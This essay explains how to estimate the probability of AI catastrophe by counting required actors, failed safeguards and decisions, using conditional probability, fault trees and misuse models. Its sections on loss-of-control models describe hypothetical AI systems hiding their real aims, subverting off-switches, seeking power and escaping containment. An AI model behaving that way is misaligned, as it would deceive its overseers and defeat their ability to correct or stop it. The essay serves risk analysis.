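# Counting the independent actors and decisions an AI catastrophe scenario requires

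## What it means to count the requirements of a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could cause harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction. Each scenario requires somebody to build or misuse a dangerous system, the measures meant to stop it to fail, and people with authority to choose badly. Counting the requirements means listing them as separate steps, estimating the probability of each, and combining the estimates into a probability for the whole scenario. Safety engineers have done this for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. In the debate about AI, the method is most useful for testing two arguments that people usually make without arithmetic. One is that catastrophe is improbable because too many things would have to go wrong. The other is that it is probable because avoiding it would require too many things to go right.

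Both arguments circulated widely in September 2026. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, saying that neither it nor its rival OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied with a version of "too many things must go wrong". He granted that machines might want to take over, that they might be superintelligent, and that nobody could unplug them. Even then, he wrote, somebody has to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to human extinction, and he had never seen anyone do it well. The journalist Carl Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about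 AI killing us all*, described two other obstacles. He argued that an AI that powerful would be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if it did attack, people would have many tools to fight back with, including other AIs of comparable power.

The rest of Hubinger's post, which Marcus reproduces, comes closest to stating the opposite view plainly: "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Nate Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, went further and called the death of everyone on Earth the most likely outcome if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. Hubinger names only one thing that has to go right, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* supplied several more that same week: kill switches and safeguards have to work against systems that may resist them, companies have to hold back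 while shareholders and investors press them to build fast, and rival developers, some of whom give their models away, have to be careful too.

Most of the public argument used single numbers. People in the field call their overall guess p(doom), and the figures Axios collected include about 20% for Elon Musk and 99.99% for the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks whose own figure is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubted that exchanging these figures is a good way to start a conversation. He also reported a forecast from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of various disasters. It gave a chance of less than 5% that AI kills roughly a billion people by 2050. The death of all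 humans by 2036 is a special case of that outcome and so cannot be more probable, yet Hubinger's figure for it is at least twice as high. The two numbers don't show whether the forecasters and Hubinger disagree about the motives of future AI systems, the strength of human defences or the physical difficulty of the killing, but a list of steps with a probability for each would.

People making such a list must also say which outcome they mean. Axios noted that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Rob Archer (2026) rightly stresses this difference in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?*, a personal newsletter. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would end civilisation as it now exists but leave survivors, so an extinction scenario needs steps that a collapse scenario doesn't.

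### Actors, safeguards and decisions

People who say a scenario needs "many things" may be counting three kinds of requirement: actors who must take part, safeguards that must fail, and decisions that must go a certain way. An Associated Press article, reprinted in Claims Journal as *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), contains an example of each, all from a 2025 report by the research organisation RAND.

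Actors are the people, organisations or AI systems whose participation the scenario needs. In RAND's bioweapon scenario, someone creates new pathogens in a laboratory, delivers them to target locations and infects large populations in several places. RAND's researchers still expected humans to oversee and carry out such an attack, so the scenario needs at least one group that wants mass death and can organise it. In a runaway AI scenario, the AI systems are the actors, and the scenario may need several, since the article describes models that coordinate with one another.

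A safeguard is anything that would stop the harm if it worked. RAND's researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause nuclear weapons to be used, because nuclear command and control systems have strict safeguards. In a smaller case, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with research that would have made the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful.

The people who make the decisions a scenario requires are mostly not trying to cause a catastrophe. For example, RAND researchers wrote that their conclusion about nuclear weapons could change if AI models became part of the nuclear "decision chain", which some government would have to choose.

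Each kind of requirement has different evidence. An estimate about actors depends on how many people have the means and the motive. A scenario that needs ten particular groups to cooperate is less likely than one that needs two, but a scenario that needs only one group out of thousands becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. Evidence about safeguards may include test results and records of past failures. Decisions depend on what the people making them stand to gain, so the commercial pressure that Axios describes matters to the count.

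The nuclear example also shows how easily a count can go wrong. The requirements "a government puts AI into the decision chain" and "the command safeguards fail" are not independent, because putting AI into the chain already weakens the safeguards. Once the first requirement is met, the second is much easier to meet. The first is also not strictly necessary, since RAND's researchers noted that an AI could instead gain unauthorised access to the systems. Anyone counting requirements therefore needs to know which must all be met, which are alternatives, and how much meeting one makes the next easier to meet.

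### How the probabilities combine

A conjunction is an event that occurs only if all of several conditions hold, and a disjunction is one that occurs if any of them holds. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* points out that a conjunction is at most as probable as its least probable condition, while a disjunction is at least as probable as its most probable one. The entry cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who models AI catastrophe as a conjunction of six conditions, and Soares, who models it as a disjunction. Both forms are simplifications, since a real disaster may occur if A and B both hold, or if C alone holds.

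"Too many things must go wrong" treats catastrophe as a conjunction, in which several failures must all occur. "Too many things must go right" treats survival as a conjunction, which makes catastrophe a disjunction because any single failure is enough.

To put a number on a conjunction one needs conditional probability, the probability of one event given that others have occurred. The probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the share of cases with A in which B happens too:

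P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A). Treat "A and B" as a single event, do the same again with a third event C, and the chain rule follows:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Suppose a commuter can get to work by car, train or bus, and stays at home only if all three fail. Over 200 winter working days, each fails on 20, so each has a 0.10 probability of failing on a given day. But hard frost tends to stop all three. On 12 of the 20 days when the car fails, the train fails too, and on 9 of those 12, so does the bus.

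| Step | Probability taken alone | Probability given the steps above it |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not start | 20/200 = 0.10 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
| There is no train | 20/200 = 0.10 | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| There is no bus | 20/200 = 0.10 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Product | 0.001 | 0.045 |

The commuter stays at home on 9 days out of 200, or 0.045. The right-hand column gives exactly this, because the 20s and 12s in 20/200 × 12/20 × 9/12 cancel and leave 9/200. The intermediate numbers would cancel whatever their values, and the calculation doesn't assume that the failures are either independent or dependent. Multiplying the probabilities taken alone gives 0.001, or one day in a thousand, which is too low by a factor of 45.

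Two events are independent if learning that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. The condition for a chain is stricter, because each step must be independent of all the earlier steps taken together. If it is met, P(B|A) equals P(B), P(C|A and B) equals P(C), and the two columns agree. Otherwise, the individual probabilities alone leave a wide range of possible values for the probability of the whole chain. For example, three failures that each occur on 20 days out of 200 might never coincide, or might fall on the same 20 days, so the probability of all three occurring on the same day could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10.

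Simple multiplication can also overstate the risk. If the bus company put on extra buses whenever the trains stopped, a train failure would make a bus failure less likely. Similarly, an AI accident that frightened governments into action might make the later steps of a scenario less likely.

Archer's newsletter shows why this matters for "too many things must go wrong". Archer writes that a hostile AI would need an army of robots, and that to build them it would need mines, refineries, chip factories and electricity, all of which people could attack. After the killing, it would need to maintain the power grids and data centres that keep it running. He notices that this last requirement overlaps with the earlier ones, since an AI with enough robots to win could also use them for repairs. The probability that it can maintain its infrastructure is far higher if we assume it has already built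 and defended an industrial base. Archer also discusses nuclear weapons and the layers of security around them. Nuclear weapons are a separate route to the same end, and an AI that took one route would not have to overcome every obstacle on the other.

None of this refutes the argument, because a conditional probability can also be low. Marcus is in effect questioning the last factor in a chain, the probability of extinction given motive, superintelligence and a failure to unplug the machines. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to the computer science and two or three vague paragraphs to the killing. He thinks that moving the necessary material around the world would take a long time, and that a coordinated global attack would be nearly impossible to prepare undetected.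 If he is right, that last factor may be small enough to make the overall probability low even if every other factor is high.

*Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (RohanS, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2026, gives a conditional estimate in the proper form. RohanS put about 90% on the claim that current AI systems try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that claim is true, he put about 80% on it staying true up to early superintelligence. By the chain rule, the probability that both claims hold is about 72%. He also believed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from misalignment would exceed 10% even if both claims were true. Another researcher, Owen Cotton-Barratt, disagreed with him on this last point, a disagreement that comparing only their p(doom) would not have revealed.

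The same arithmetic applies to survival. If catastrophe needs five failures, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before it, then by the chain rule the probability of catastrophe is about 33%. If survival instead needs five successes, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before it, then the probability of survival is about 33% and that of catastrophe is about 67%. To estimate the risk from a list of five requirements, one therefore has to know which outcome needs all five.

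### From reactor studies to the regulation of AI

The method came to AI from engineering. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first large-scale use of fault trees, diagrams that trace a disaster back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The aerospace and chemical industries developed the technique further. Researchers began to draw fault trees for AI catastrophes in 2016, and from 2021 Carlsmith and others published estimates that multiply the probabilities of a chain of conditions. Since 2025 several groups have built quantitative models of particular AI risks. Some estimate the risk scenario by scenario, and others use Bayesian networks, which represent each event together with the events that its probability depends on. This addresses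 the problem of the frozen commuter. In a cyberattack with several stages, the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones have, but Jackson and colleagues point out that simpler models of cyber risk often treat such variables as independent or only weakly correlated.

Regulators now ask for this kind of work without saying how to do it. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act covers providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Jackson and colleagues report that it calls on signatories to model and estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3, on modelling, requires "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define the phrase and, by their account, experts have reached no consensus on it. They find the same gap in California's SB 53 and in the commitments that 16 AI developers made at a summit in Seoul. Under both, developers are to assess the risks but can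 largely decide the details of the method themselves.

A developer could borrow the reactor engineers' methods, but classical risk assessment assumes that the analyst can identify most ways of failing in advance. Jackson and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for a machine with known components and a known operating range, but a poor fit for general-purpose AI systems, which work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. An analyst who correctly multiplies the probabilities of the steps in one scenario may still have missed another scenario.

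## Drawing a scenario as a fault tree

A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards, which helps an analyst find the scenarios that a single story leaves out. Bell Labs engineers introduced the method in the 1960s to study a ballistic missile (Ruijters and Stoelinga, *Fault Tree Analysis*). NASA was slower to rely on it. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an early calculation gave Apollo astronauts a very low chance of getting to the Moon and back, and the result discouraged the agency from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

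### Building the tree

The top event is the outcome whose causes the analyst wants to find, and the rest of the tree depends on how the analyst defines it. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise defining success first. If a cooling system works when two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or to run for 12 hours. "An AI catastrophe" is too vague to be a top event, but "Before 2035, an attack that uses an AI system kills at least a million people" is usable because one could later tell whether it had happened.

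The definition also sets boundaries. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), written for the US nuclear regulator, gives the example of a telephone. Someone who can't hear the bell from the far end of the house need only study the telephone, but someone who hears static on the line may have to study the network outside. The analysis needs a time boundary too. A car owner who sells after two years needs a different maintenance policy from one who plans to keep the car as long as possible. Similarly, a catastrophe by 2030 and a catastrophe by 2070 are different top events, and a tree for one developer's models leaves out every other developer's.

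Next the analyst identifies the immediate causes of the top event, which Stamatelatos and colleagues call thinking small. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to "the water company has cut off the supply" will miss the blocked tap and the burst pipe. Explaining a deadly AI-assisted epidemic by "the model had a harmful aim" makes the same kind of jump. The immediate cause is that a pathogen infected a great many people, and an analyst who works back from there will also find human attackers and laboratory accidents among the possible causes.

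The analyst then connects the causes to the event above them with a gate. An AND gate needs all of its inputs to occur. For example, a spacecraft loses power only if both fuel cells and the battery fail. An OR gate needs at least one input to occur. A valve may be closed because the hardware broke, somebody made a mistake or a test is under way, and each of these is a more specific way for the valve to be closed. When one input to an AND gate affects another, Stamatelatos and colleagues tell the analyst to write the affected input as "B given the occurrence of A", and a third input as depending on both of the others. The probabilities of these inputs are the conditional probabilities in the chain rule.

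The "No Miracles Rule" of fault tree analysis bears on the claim that too many things must go wrong. Under this rule, an analyst may not assume that a lucky, unexpected breakdown will interrupt the disaster. A safeguard that would stop an attack by working normally belongs in the tree, because the attack can succeed only if that safeguard fails. The chance that the attackers' equipment will break on the day does not count as a safeguard.

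The analyst asks the same questions about each cause in turn until reaching steps whose probability somebody can estimate. Vesely and colleagues would stop at component failures for which data exist. Stamatelatos and colleagues have seen more trees go too deep than not deep enough. An analyst could split a valve into over a hundred parts, but would find hardly any failure data for them and would lose track of the valve as a whole. The tree still has to go deep enough to show when two components rely on the same power supply.

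Data are scarcer for AI. Most published estimates measure what a model can do, and Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. A high score on a hacking test is evidence about one step, but not about whether anyone will use the skill, against which target, or with what result.

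### From the tree to a number

A finished tree can contain many routes to the top event, a route being a set of steps that together suffice for it. A minimal cut set is a route from which no step can be removed, and its order is the number of steps in it. Finding the minimal cut sets matters because the drawing can mislead. Ruijters and Stoelinga give the example of a computer with two processors, either of which can do the work alone. Both draw on one power supply. Leaving out the memory, the computing units stop if

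(processor 1 fails OR power fails) AND (processor 2 fails OR power fails)

The AND gate suggests that two things must go wrong. Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations:

- processor 1 and processor 2 fail
- processor 1 and the power fail
- the power and processor 2 fail
- the power fails (it appears in both brackets, but it is one event)

The two middle combinations include an unnecessary step, since losing the power is enough. That leaves two minimal cut sets, one of order two and one of order one. In the full example, the computer also has a bus, which it needs, and three memory units, of which it needs two. It therefore has six minimal cut sets whenever it is in use, two of which are single failures. Ruijters and Stoelinga regard cut sets with very few elements as a possible sign of a vulnerable design.

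The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set occurs in full. When the probabilities are small, analysts add them up:

P(top event) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

Each M is a minimal cut set, and the chain rule gives its probability. The sum is slightly too high, because it counts the cases in which two cut sets occur together twice. For two cut sets the exact formula removes the double count:

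P(M₁ or M₂) = P(M₁) + P(M₂) − P(M₁ and M₂)

According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, the approximation is accurate to within about 10% if the individual steps have probabilities below 0.1, and analysts should use a more exact method if the sum exceeds 0.1. People who think an AI catastrophe is likely often use much larger probabilities. For two independent routes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, adding gives an impossible 1.3, while the exact formula gives 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.42 = 0.88.

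### An invented example

Suppose the top event is that a particular AI model causes at least a million deaths within five years of its release. An analyst finds two ways this could happen and draws the following tree. Every number in it is invented, and each is conditional on the steps above it under the same gate.

- The model causes at least a million deaths (OR gate)
  - The model attacks on its own account (AND gate)
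    - Training has given it a harmful aim: 0.1
    - Testing before release misses the aim: 0.1
    - Monitoring during use misses the attack: 0.1
    - The emergency shutdown fails: 0.1
  - A thief attacks with the model (AND gate)
    - Somebody steals the model: 0.02
    - The thief succeeds in misusing it on this scale: 0.05

The example assumes that a model with a harmful aim will succeed unless one of the three checks stops it.

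| Minimal cut set | Order | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful aim and three failed checks | 4 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| Theft and successful misuse | 2 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 |
| Sum | | 0.0011 |

If the two routes are independent, the exact answer is 0.0010999, so the error in the approximation is negligible here. About 91% of the risk comes from the theft.

A sceptic who had heard only about the rogue model could correctly multiply the probabilities of its four steps and get one chance in ten thousand. That figure is right for the route, but the probability of the catastrophe is 11 times higher. Adding a fourth check that fails one time in ten to the rogue-model route would lower the total only from 0.0011 to 0.00101, whereas halving the chance of theft would lower it to 0.0006. The number of steps in one story therefore matters less than the shortest and likeliest routes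 missing from it. A short route isn't always a likely one, since a single step with a probability of one in a million would add less to the total than the four-step route does. Which route is likelier can also change with the estimates. If the monitoring and the shutdown each failed half the time once the earlier checks had failed, perhaps through some shared cause, the probability of the rogue-model route would rise to 0.0025, making it the likelier of the two.

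Real fault trees are often just as lopsided. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the top event's probability. They also call a result of one in a billion or less "fictitious" and say it generally means that the analyst has missed the likelier ways for the top event to occur.

A sceptic can still argue well from a fault tree by finding a step that every route needs. For example, "A and either B or C" has the minimal cut sets {A, B} and {A, C}. Both include A, so the scenario can't be likelier than A, however many alternatives to B and C there are. Kaveh's argument about the killing works this way. To defeat it, an opponent would have to show that the killing is likelier than Kaveh thinks, for instance because some methods are much easier than others.

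### A fault tree for superintelligence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) applies the method to a scenario in which people build a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly until it is far more intelligent than humans in every respect. The top event is the superintelligence causing a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction. Barrett and Baum deliberately leave open what else would count as a major catastrophe. They assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself, but admit that people could contest this.

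An AND gate below the top event joins two main branches. On one, a superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world completely. On the other, it uses this power unsafely. Each branch needs three conditions, so the catastrophe needs six:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody creates a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
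- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting unsafely.

The tree has six necessary conditions, and most of the alternative ways to meet them appear further down. Developers could create a seed AI in several ways, including by building a system with human-level general intelligence, a narrower system that excels at AI research, or one based partly on the human brain. They could also emulate a whole brain, which requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model, and running the model as a simulation. Counting the catch-all entries, the tree contains seven ways to create a seed AI. Even if each of the other five conditions were a single step, the tree would already have seven minimal cut sets, six of order six and one, for brain emulation, of order eight. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so the tree doesn't show that the catastrophe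 is probable, but readers can infer little about the risk from the number of necessary conditions.

The choice of gates matters more, and Barrett and Baum are inconsistent about it at one point. They write that containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. They then restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping containment. If each safeguard had an independent 50% chance of failing, the "or" version would give a 75% chance of failure and the "and" version 25%. They define containment as any measure that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, which fits the "and" version because one working measure would be enough.

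Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum are unsure which gate to use. To make an AI's goals safe, developers could build in safety measures beforehand, train the AI as it improves itself, or both. If either approach is enough, catastrophe requires both to fail, and the tree needs an AND gate. If safety depends on both, a single failure is enough for catastrophe, and the tree needs an OR gate. They label this gate, and another like it, "AND/OR?", and suggest that an analyst could try each combination and perhaps assign it a probability. They are unsure which argument holds here, that too many things must go wrong for a catastrophe or that too many must go right for safety.

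Barrett and Baum meant the model to aid communication and decisions, and to give others a framework to which they could add numbers. They attach possible interventions to the steps that each might affect. For instance, boards that review risky research could influence whether anyone creates a seed AI, and confining the AI could make its escape less likely. They also meant the tree to help people see the main uncertainties and which early events to watch for. It covers only catastrophes that follow from self-improvement, so it excludes scenarios such as a thief misusing an ordinary model.

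### Putting numbers on loss of control

A preprint posted in June 2026 does give numbers, but for a different top event, in which humans lose control by 2070 of advanced AI that can pursue its own strategies. It combines a fault tree with an event tree, which starts from the top event and follows its consequences forward. The fault tree has six threats, each with two or three barriers that must all fail. The last column shows the products of the preprint's central estimates.

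| Threat | Probability of the threat | Probability that each barrier fails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI rapidly improves itself | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.016 |
| It seeks power and resources | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.55, 0.40 | 0.020 |
| It hides its real aims | 0.20 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Its values become impossible to correct | 0.12 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.015 |
| It subverts its off-switches | 0.14 | 0.65, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.022 |
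| People misuse it as a weapon | 0.10 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.025 |

The products add up to about 0.12. Misuse starts with the lowest probability of any threat but contributes the second-largest share of the total, because only two barriers could stop it. To allow for uncertainty, the preprint gives each input a range and recalculates the total 1,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges. The median result is a 12.8% chance of losing control, and 90% of results fall between 11.3% and 14.4%.

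That interval is much narrower than current knowledge justifies. The simulation draws every input separately, so a high value for one threat tends to cancel a low value for another. When the preprint instead sets all six threat probabilities to their low or high values together, the result ranges from about 8.2% to 17.9%. Touzet and colleagues complain that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between events, and their complaint applies to the preprint. It acknowledges treating the barriers as independent and the threats as mutually exclusive, but the same alignment techniques guard against three of the threats, and an AI that subverts its off-switches is probably also seeking power.

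A more basic weakness is that the inputs come from earlier books, reports and surveys, few of which estimated the quantity in question. The notes often describe a figure as an inference with no direct quotation behind it. The 18% for power-seeking, for example, rests partly on a survey in which the median expert gave a 5% chance of extinction, and the note on the failure of alignment techniques cites overall estimates of AI risk of about one in ten. The preprint then presents the agreement between its 12.8% and expert opinion as a point in its favour. But opinions of the same kind went into the calculation, and dividing an expert's overall guess among the branches of a tree and adding the pieces up again produces no new evidence.

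The event tree rates the severity of six consequences, from economic breakdown to extinction, at between 7 and 10, and arrives at an "expected severity" of 1.85 out of 10. The preprint describes this as the severity to expect if control is lost, and cites it as evidence that measures to limit the damage would mostly work. But the formula also multiplies by the probability of losing control, 12.8%, and the score is low largely for that reason. Dividing by 12.8% gives about 14, which exceeds the maximum of 10 because the formula adds up the scores of consequences that could occur together.

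### What could cause a disaster and what did

Minimal cut sets describe what could cause the top event. After a disaster, investigators want to know what did cause it, and the causes can be far fewer than the failures they find. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) illustrates the difference with a lock in Utrecht, where an underwater camera shows fish waiting to pass. Members of the public who see a fish online can ring a virtual doorbell, and the lock's operator can also watch the camera. The lock fails to open if the electricity fails or if neither the public nor the operator acts. The minimal cut sets are therefore {electricity} and {public, operator}.

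Suppose the electricity fails on a day when nobody rings the bell but the operator is watching. The power failure alone caused the lock to stay shut. The public's inattention could have helped to keep it shut on another day, but it made no difference here because the operator had seen the fish. Caltais and colleagues prove a general version of this for trees in which no event feeds into more than one gate. Under two of the three standard definitions of an actual cause, a basic failure caused the top event exactly when it belongs to a minimal cut set whose steps all occurred.

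Under the third definition, the cause is the smallest set of failures whose absence would have prevented the outcome. Suppose the electricity, the public and the operator had all failed. The other two definitions would make each failure a cause. Under the third, the cause is the power failure together with either the public's failure or the operator's, because restoring the electricity alone would not have opened the lock.

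In the invented example, suppose that a thief uses the stolen model to kill a million people. Investigators then discover that the model also had a harmful aim of its own, which testing had missed but the model never acted on. Four things went wrong, but the disaster needed only the theft and the misuse. The harmful aim and the failure to detect it belong to another route to disaster, which was never completed. They would still be worth correcting because that route might be completed in the future.

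## Deciding what counts as one actor, one failure or one decision

The number of steps in a minimal cut set depends on how the analyst has divided up the scenario. Suppose a company has a 72% chance of releasing a dangerous model. An analyst could draw this as one step, "the company releases the model". But the decision might pass through four meetings. A safety committee has an 80% chance of approving the release, the executives then have a 90% chance of agreeing, and the board and the launch team always follow the executives. Drawing each meeting as a step adds three steps to the scenario and leaves its probability unchanged:

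0.8 × 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.72

If someone assigns the whole decision's 72% probability to each of its four meetings and multiplies, they get 27%, and counting more meetings lowers the result further.

Harms raise the same difficulty. One could divide the harm from AI-generated disinformation by the day of the week on which people distribute it. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses this example to argue that the choice of division is partly practical, and that dividing by weekday is neither natural nor useful. We therefore learn little from a sceptic's claim that a scenario needs twelve things to go wrong unless we know what the sceptic counted as one thing.

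### Tests for a separate step

One useful test is whether a step could have gone differently, given the steps before it. The board and the launch team fail this test because they never refuse what the executives have approved, so requiring their cooperation doesn't make the scenario any less likely. They may still belong in the diagram, since the company could make the board a real check by giving it the information and the power to refuse.

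Two steps may also describe the same obstacle. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) bases its scenarios on a standard list of 14 things that hackers do, one of which is evading defences. The paper sometimes leaves this step out or treats it as certain to succeed. A hacker who is already running a malicious program on a company's computer has got past the antivirus software, so a separate step for evading it would count that obstacle twice.

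The count also depends on whether somebody else could have taken the step. A criminal who needs stolen passwords can buy them from many brokers. "Broker A sells the passwords" might be improbable, but the scenario only requires that some broker sell them. The same goes for "company X builds the dangerous model" if a rival would have built it a year later. Whether the rival counts as a replacement depends on the deadline in the top event, since a year's delay matters less when the deadline is further off.

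Finally, the scenario may not need the step. When a gang encrypts a company's files and demands a ransom, the victim pays about 30% of the time. In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, an attack has a 6.4% chance of succeeding technically, and adding "the victim pays" as a step would lower this to 1.9%. But the victim has to repair its systems whether or not it pays, so most of the harm occurs anyway. Murray and colleagues therefore leave payment out of the chain and include the average ransom in their estimate of the harm.

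These tests remove steps that shouldn't be there, but they don't settle how finely to divide the rest. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), generally divides a step until an expert can estimate each part. Smaller parts are easier to compare with test results, and they show where a defence would help most. But an expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on what is known about how often such hackers succeed. If the analyst replaces that question with questions about particular techniques, the answers will leave out any technique the analyst forgot. Different experts may also imagine different attacks while answering, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could really happen.

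The chance of success also depends on whether an actor can try more than one method. For example, a hacker might have a 0.6 probability of getting data out of a building through the internet and a 0.3 probability of getting it out through an insider with a USB stick. If the hacker can try both independently, the probability of success is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72. But trying one method might expose the operation and rule out the other. Murray and colleagues use a separate "CHOICE" gate for such cases, in which a hacker who chooses the better method has only a 0.6 probability of success.

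### Actors who must all take part and actors who can replace one another

In the invented example of the rogue model and the thief, one AI model had a probability of 0.0011 of causing a million deaths. Suppose that five developers each release a model with that risk, and that the top event is now that any of the five models causes such a disaster. The world avoids the top event only if every model avoids it. One model does so with a probability of 1 − p, and if the models are independent, n of them all do so with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one disaster is therefore

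P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For five developers this is 1 − 0.9989⁵ ≈ 0.0055, or 0.55%. It would be about 10% with 100 developers and about 50% with 630. Developers who share methods or suppliers may not be independent, in which case the formula needs changing. If the disaster instead needed all five models to go wrong separately, the same 0.0011 would give a probability of about 1.6 in a million billion. Both calculations for five developers use the same number of actors, so anyone who cites that number as a reason for or against worry has to say whether the scenario needs all of them to fail or any one of them.

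Actors who can replace one another may bring about a bad result even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne strain of HIV while working on a vaccine. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

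The unilateralist's curse arises when several people can each bring about an outcome alone, the others cannot prevent or reverse it, and each person acts only if they believe acting would be good overall. They form these beliefs separately, and each may be mistaken. The outcome then depends on whoever has the most favourable view of acting, and the larger the group, the more likely it is that someone's view is far too favourable.

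Suppose five laboratories each hold a copy of a model that would do more harm than good if published. Each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing it would be beneficial. The chance that the model is published depends heavily on how many of the laboratories have to agree to publish it.

| Laboratories that must favour publication | Probability of publication |
|---|---|
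| Any one of the five | 67% |
| At least three of the five | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.03% |

The laboratories are equally careful in every row. If they all relied on the same flawed safety test and always reached the same conclusion, the probability would be 20% in every row, and requiring unanimity would add no protection. The unilateralist's curse also weakens if the laboratories compare their reasons before acting, or if each agrees to hold back when most of the others object. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone.

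They also point out the reverse problem, that a group will block too many beneficial projects if any one member can block them. An agreement among AI developers to delay a dangerous kind of system might have this structure, since one developer who wrongly thinks the delay is harmful could ruin it. A company that breaks the agreement for money is a different case, because the curse concerns honest mistakes about the common good. The formula for "at least one" still applies to greedy or malicious actors, but better discussion among them would not solve the problem.

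### How models of AI misuse count attackers

The most detailed attempt to count actors in AI risk comes from SaferAI, the research organisation behind both of the papers on misuse. Its researchers multiply four quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI could bring in new criminals, let existing ones work faster, make each attempt more likely to succeed or help them do more damage. A single probability of "misuse" would not distinguish between these effects.

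Of the nine cyber scenarios that they model, the one they describe in most detail concerns ransomware. A gang breaks into a business with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software that faces the internet, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands money. Before considering the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues estimate the annual harm as

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

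The figure of 10 itself depends on several judgements. The calculation starts with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from its makers, and assumes that about 200 of these are organised gangs. It then applies three estimates: 40% of the gangs attack businesses of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw. The result is about nine, rounded to ten. The estimated range runs from 1 gang to 40, so "10 actors" is much less precise than it looks.

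Each of these ten actors is a group of about ten people that makes 200 attempts a year. Counting 100 people who each make 20 attempts a year gives the same total of 2,000. Either unit works as long as the other factors change with it. Counting 100 people but keeping 200 attempts for each would overstate the risk tenfold.

The scenario also shows that a long chain of steps can succeed many times a year if it is attempted often enough. The model has eleven steps up to the encryption of the files, and even if we treat the first two as certain, the gang must succeed at nine more. If 6.4% of attacks succeed, each of those nine steps must succeed about 74% of the time on average. Roughly 15 out of 16 attacks fail, but with 2,000 attempts a year, about 128 succeed. The number of things that have to go right is therefore a good reason to expect any one attack to fail, but not a reason to expect that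 none will succeed.

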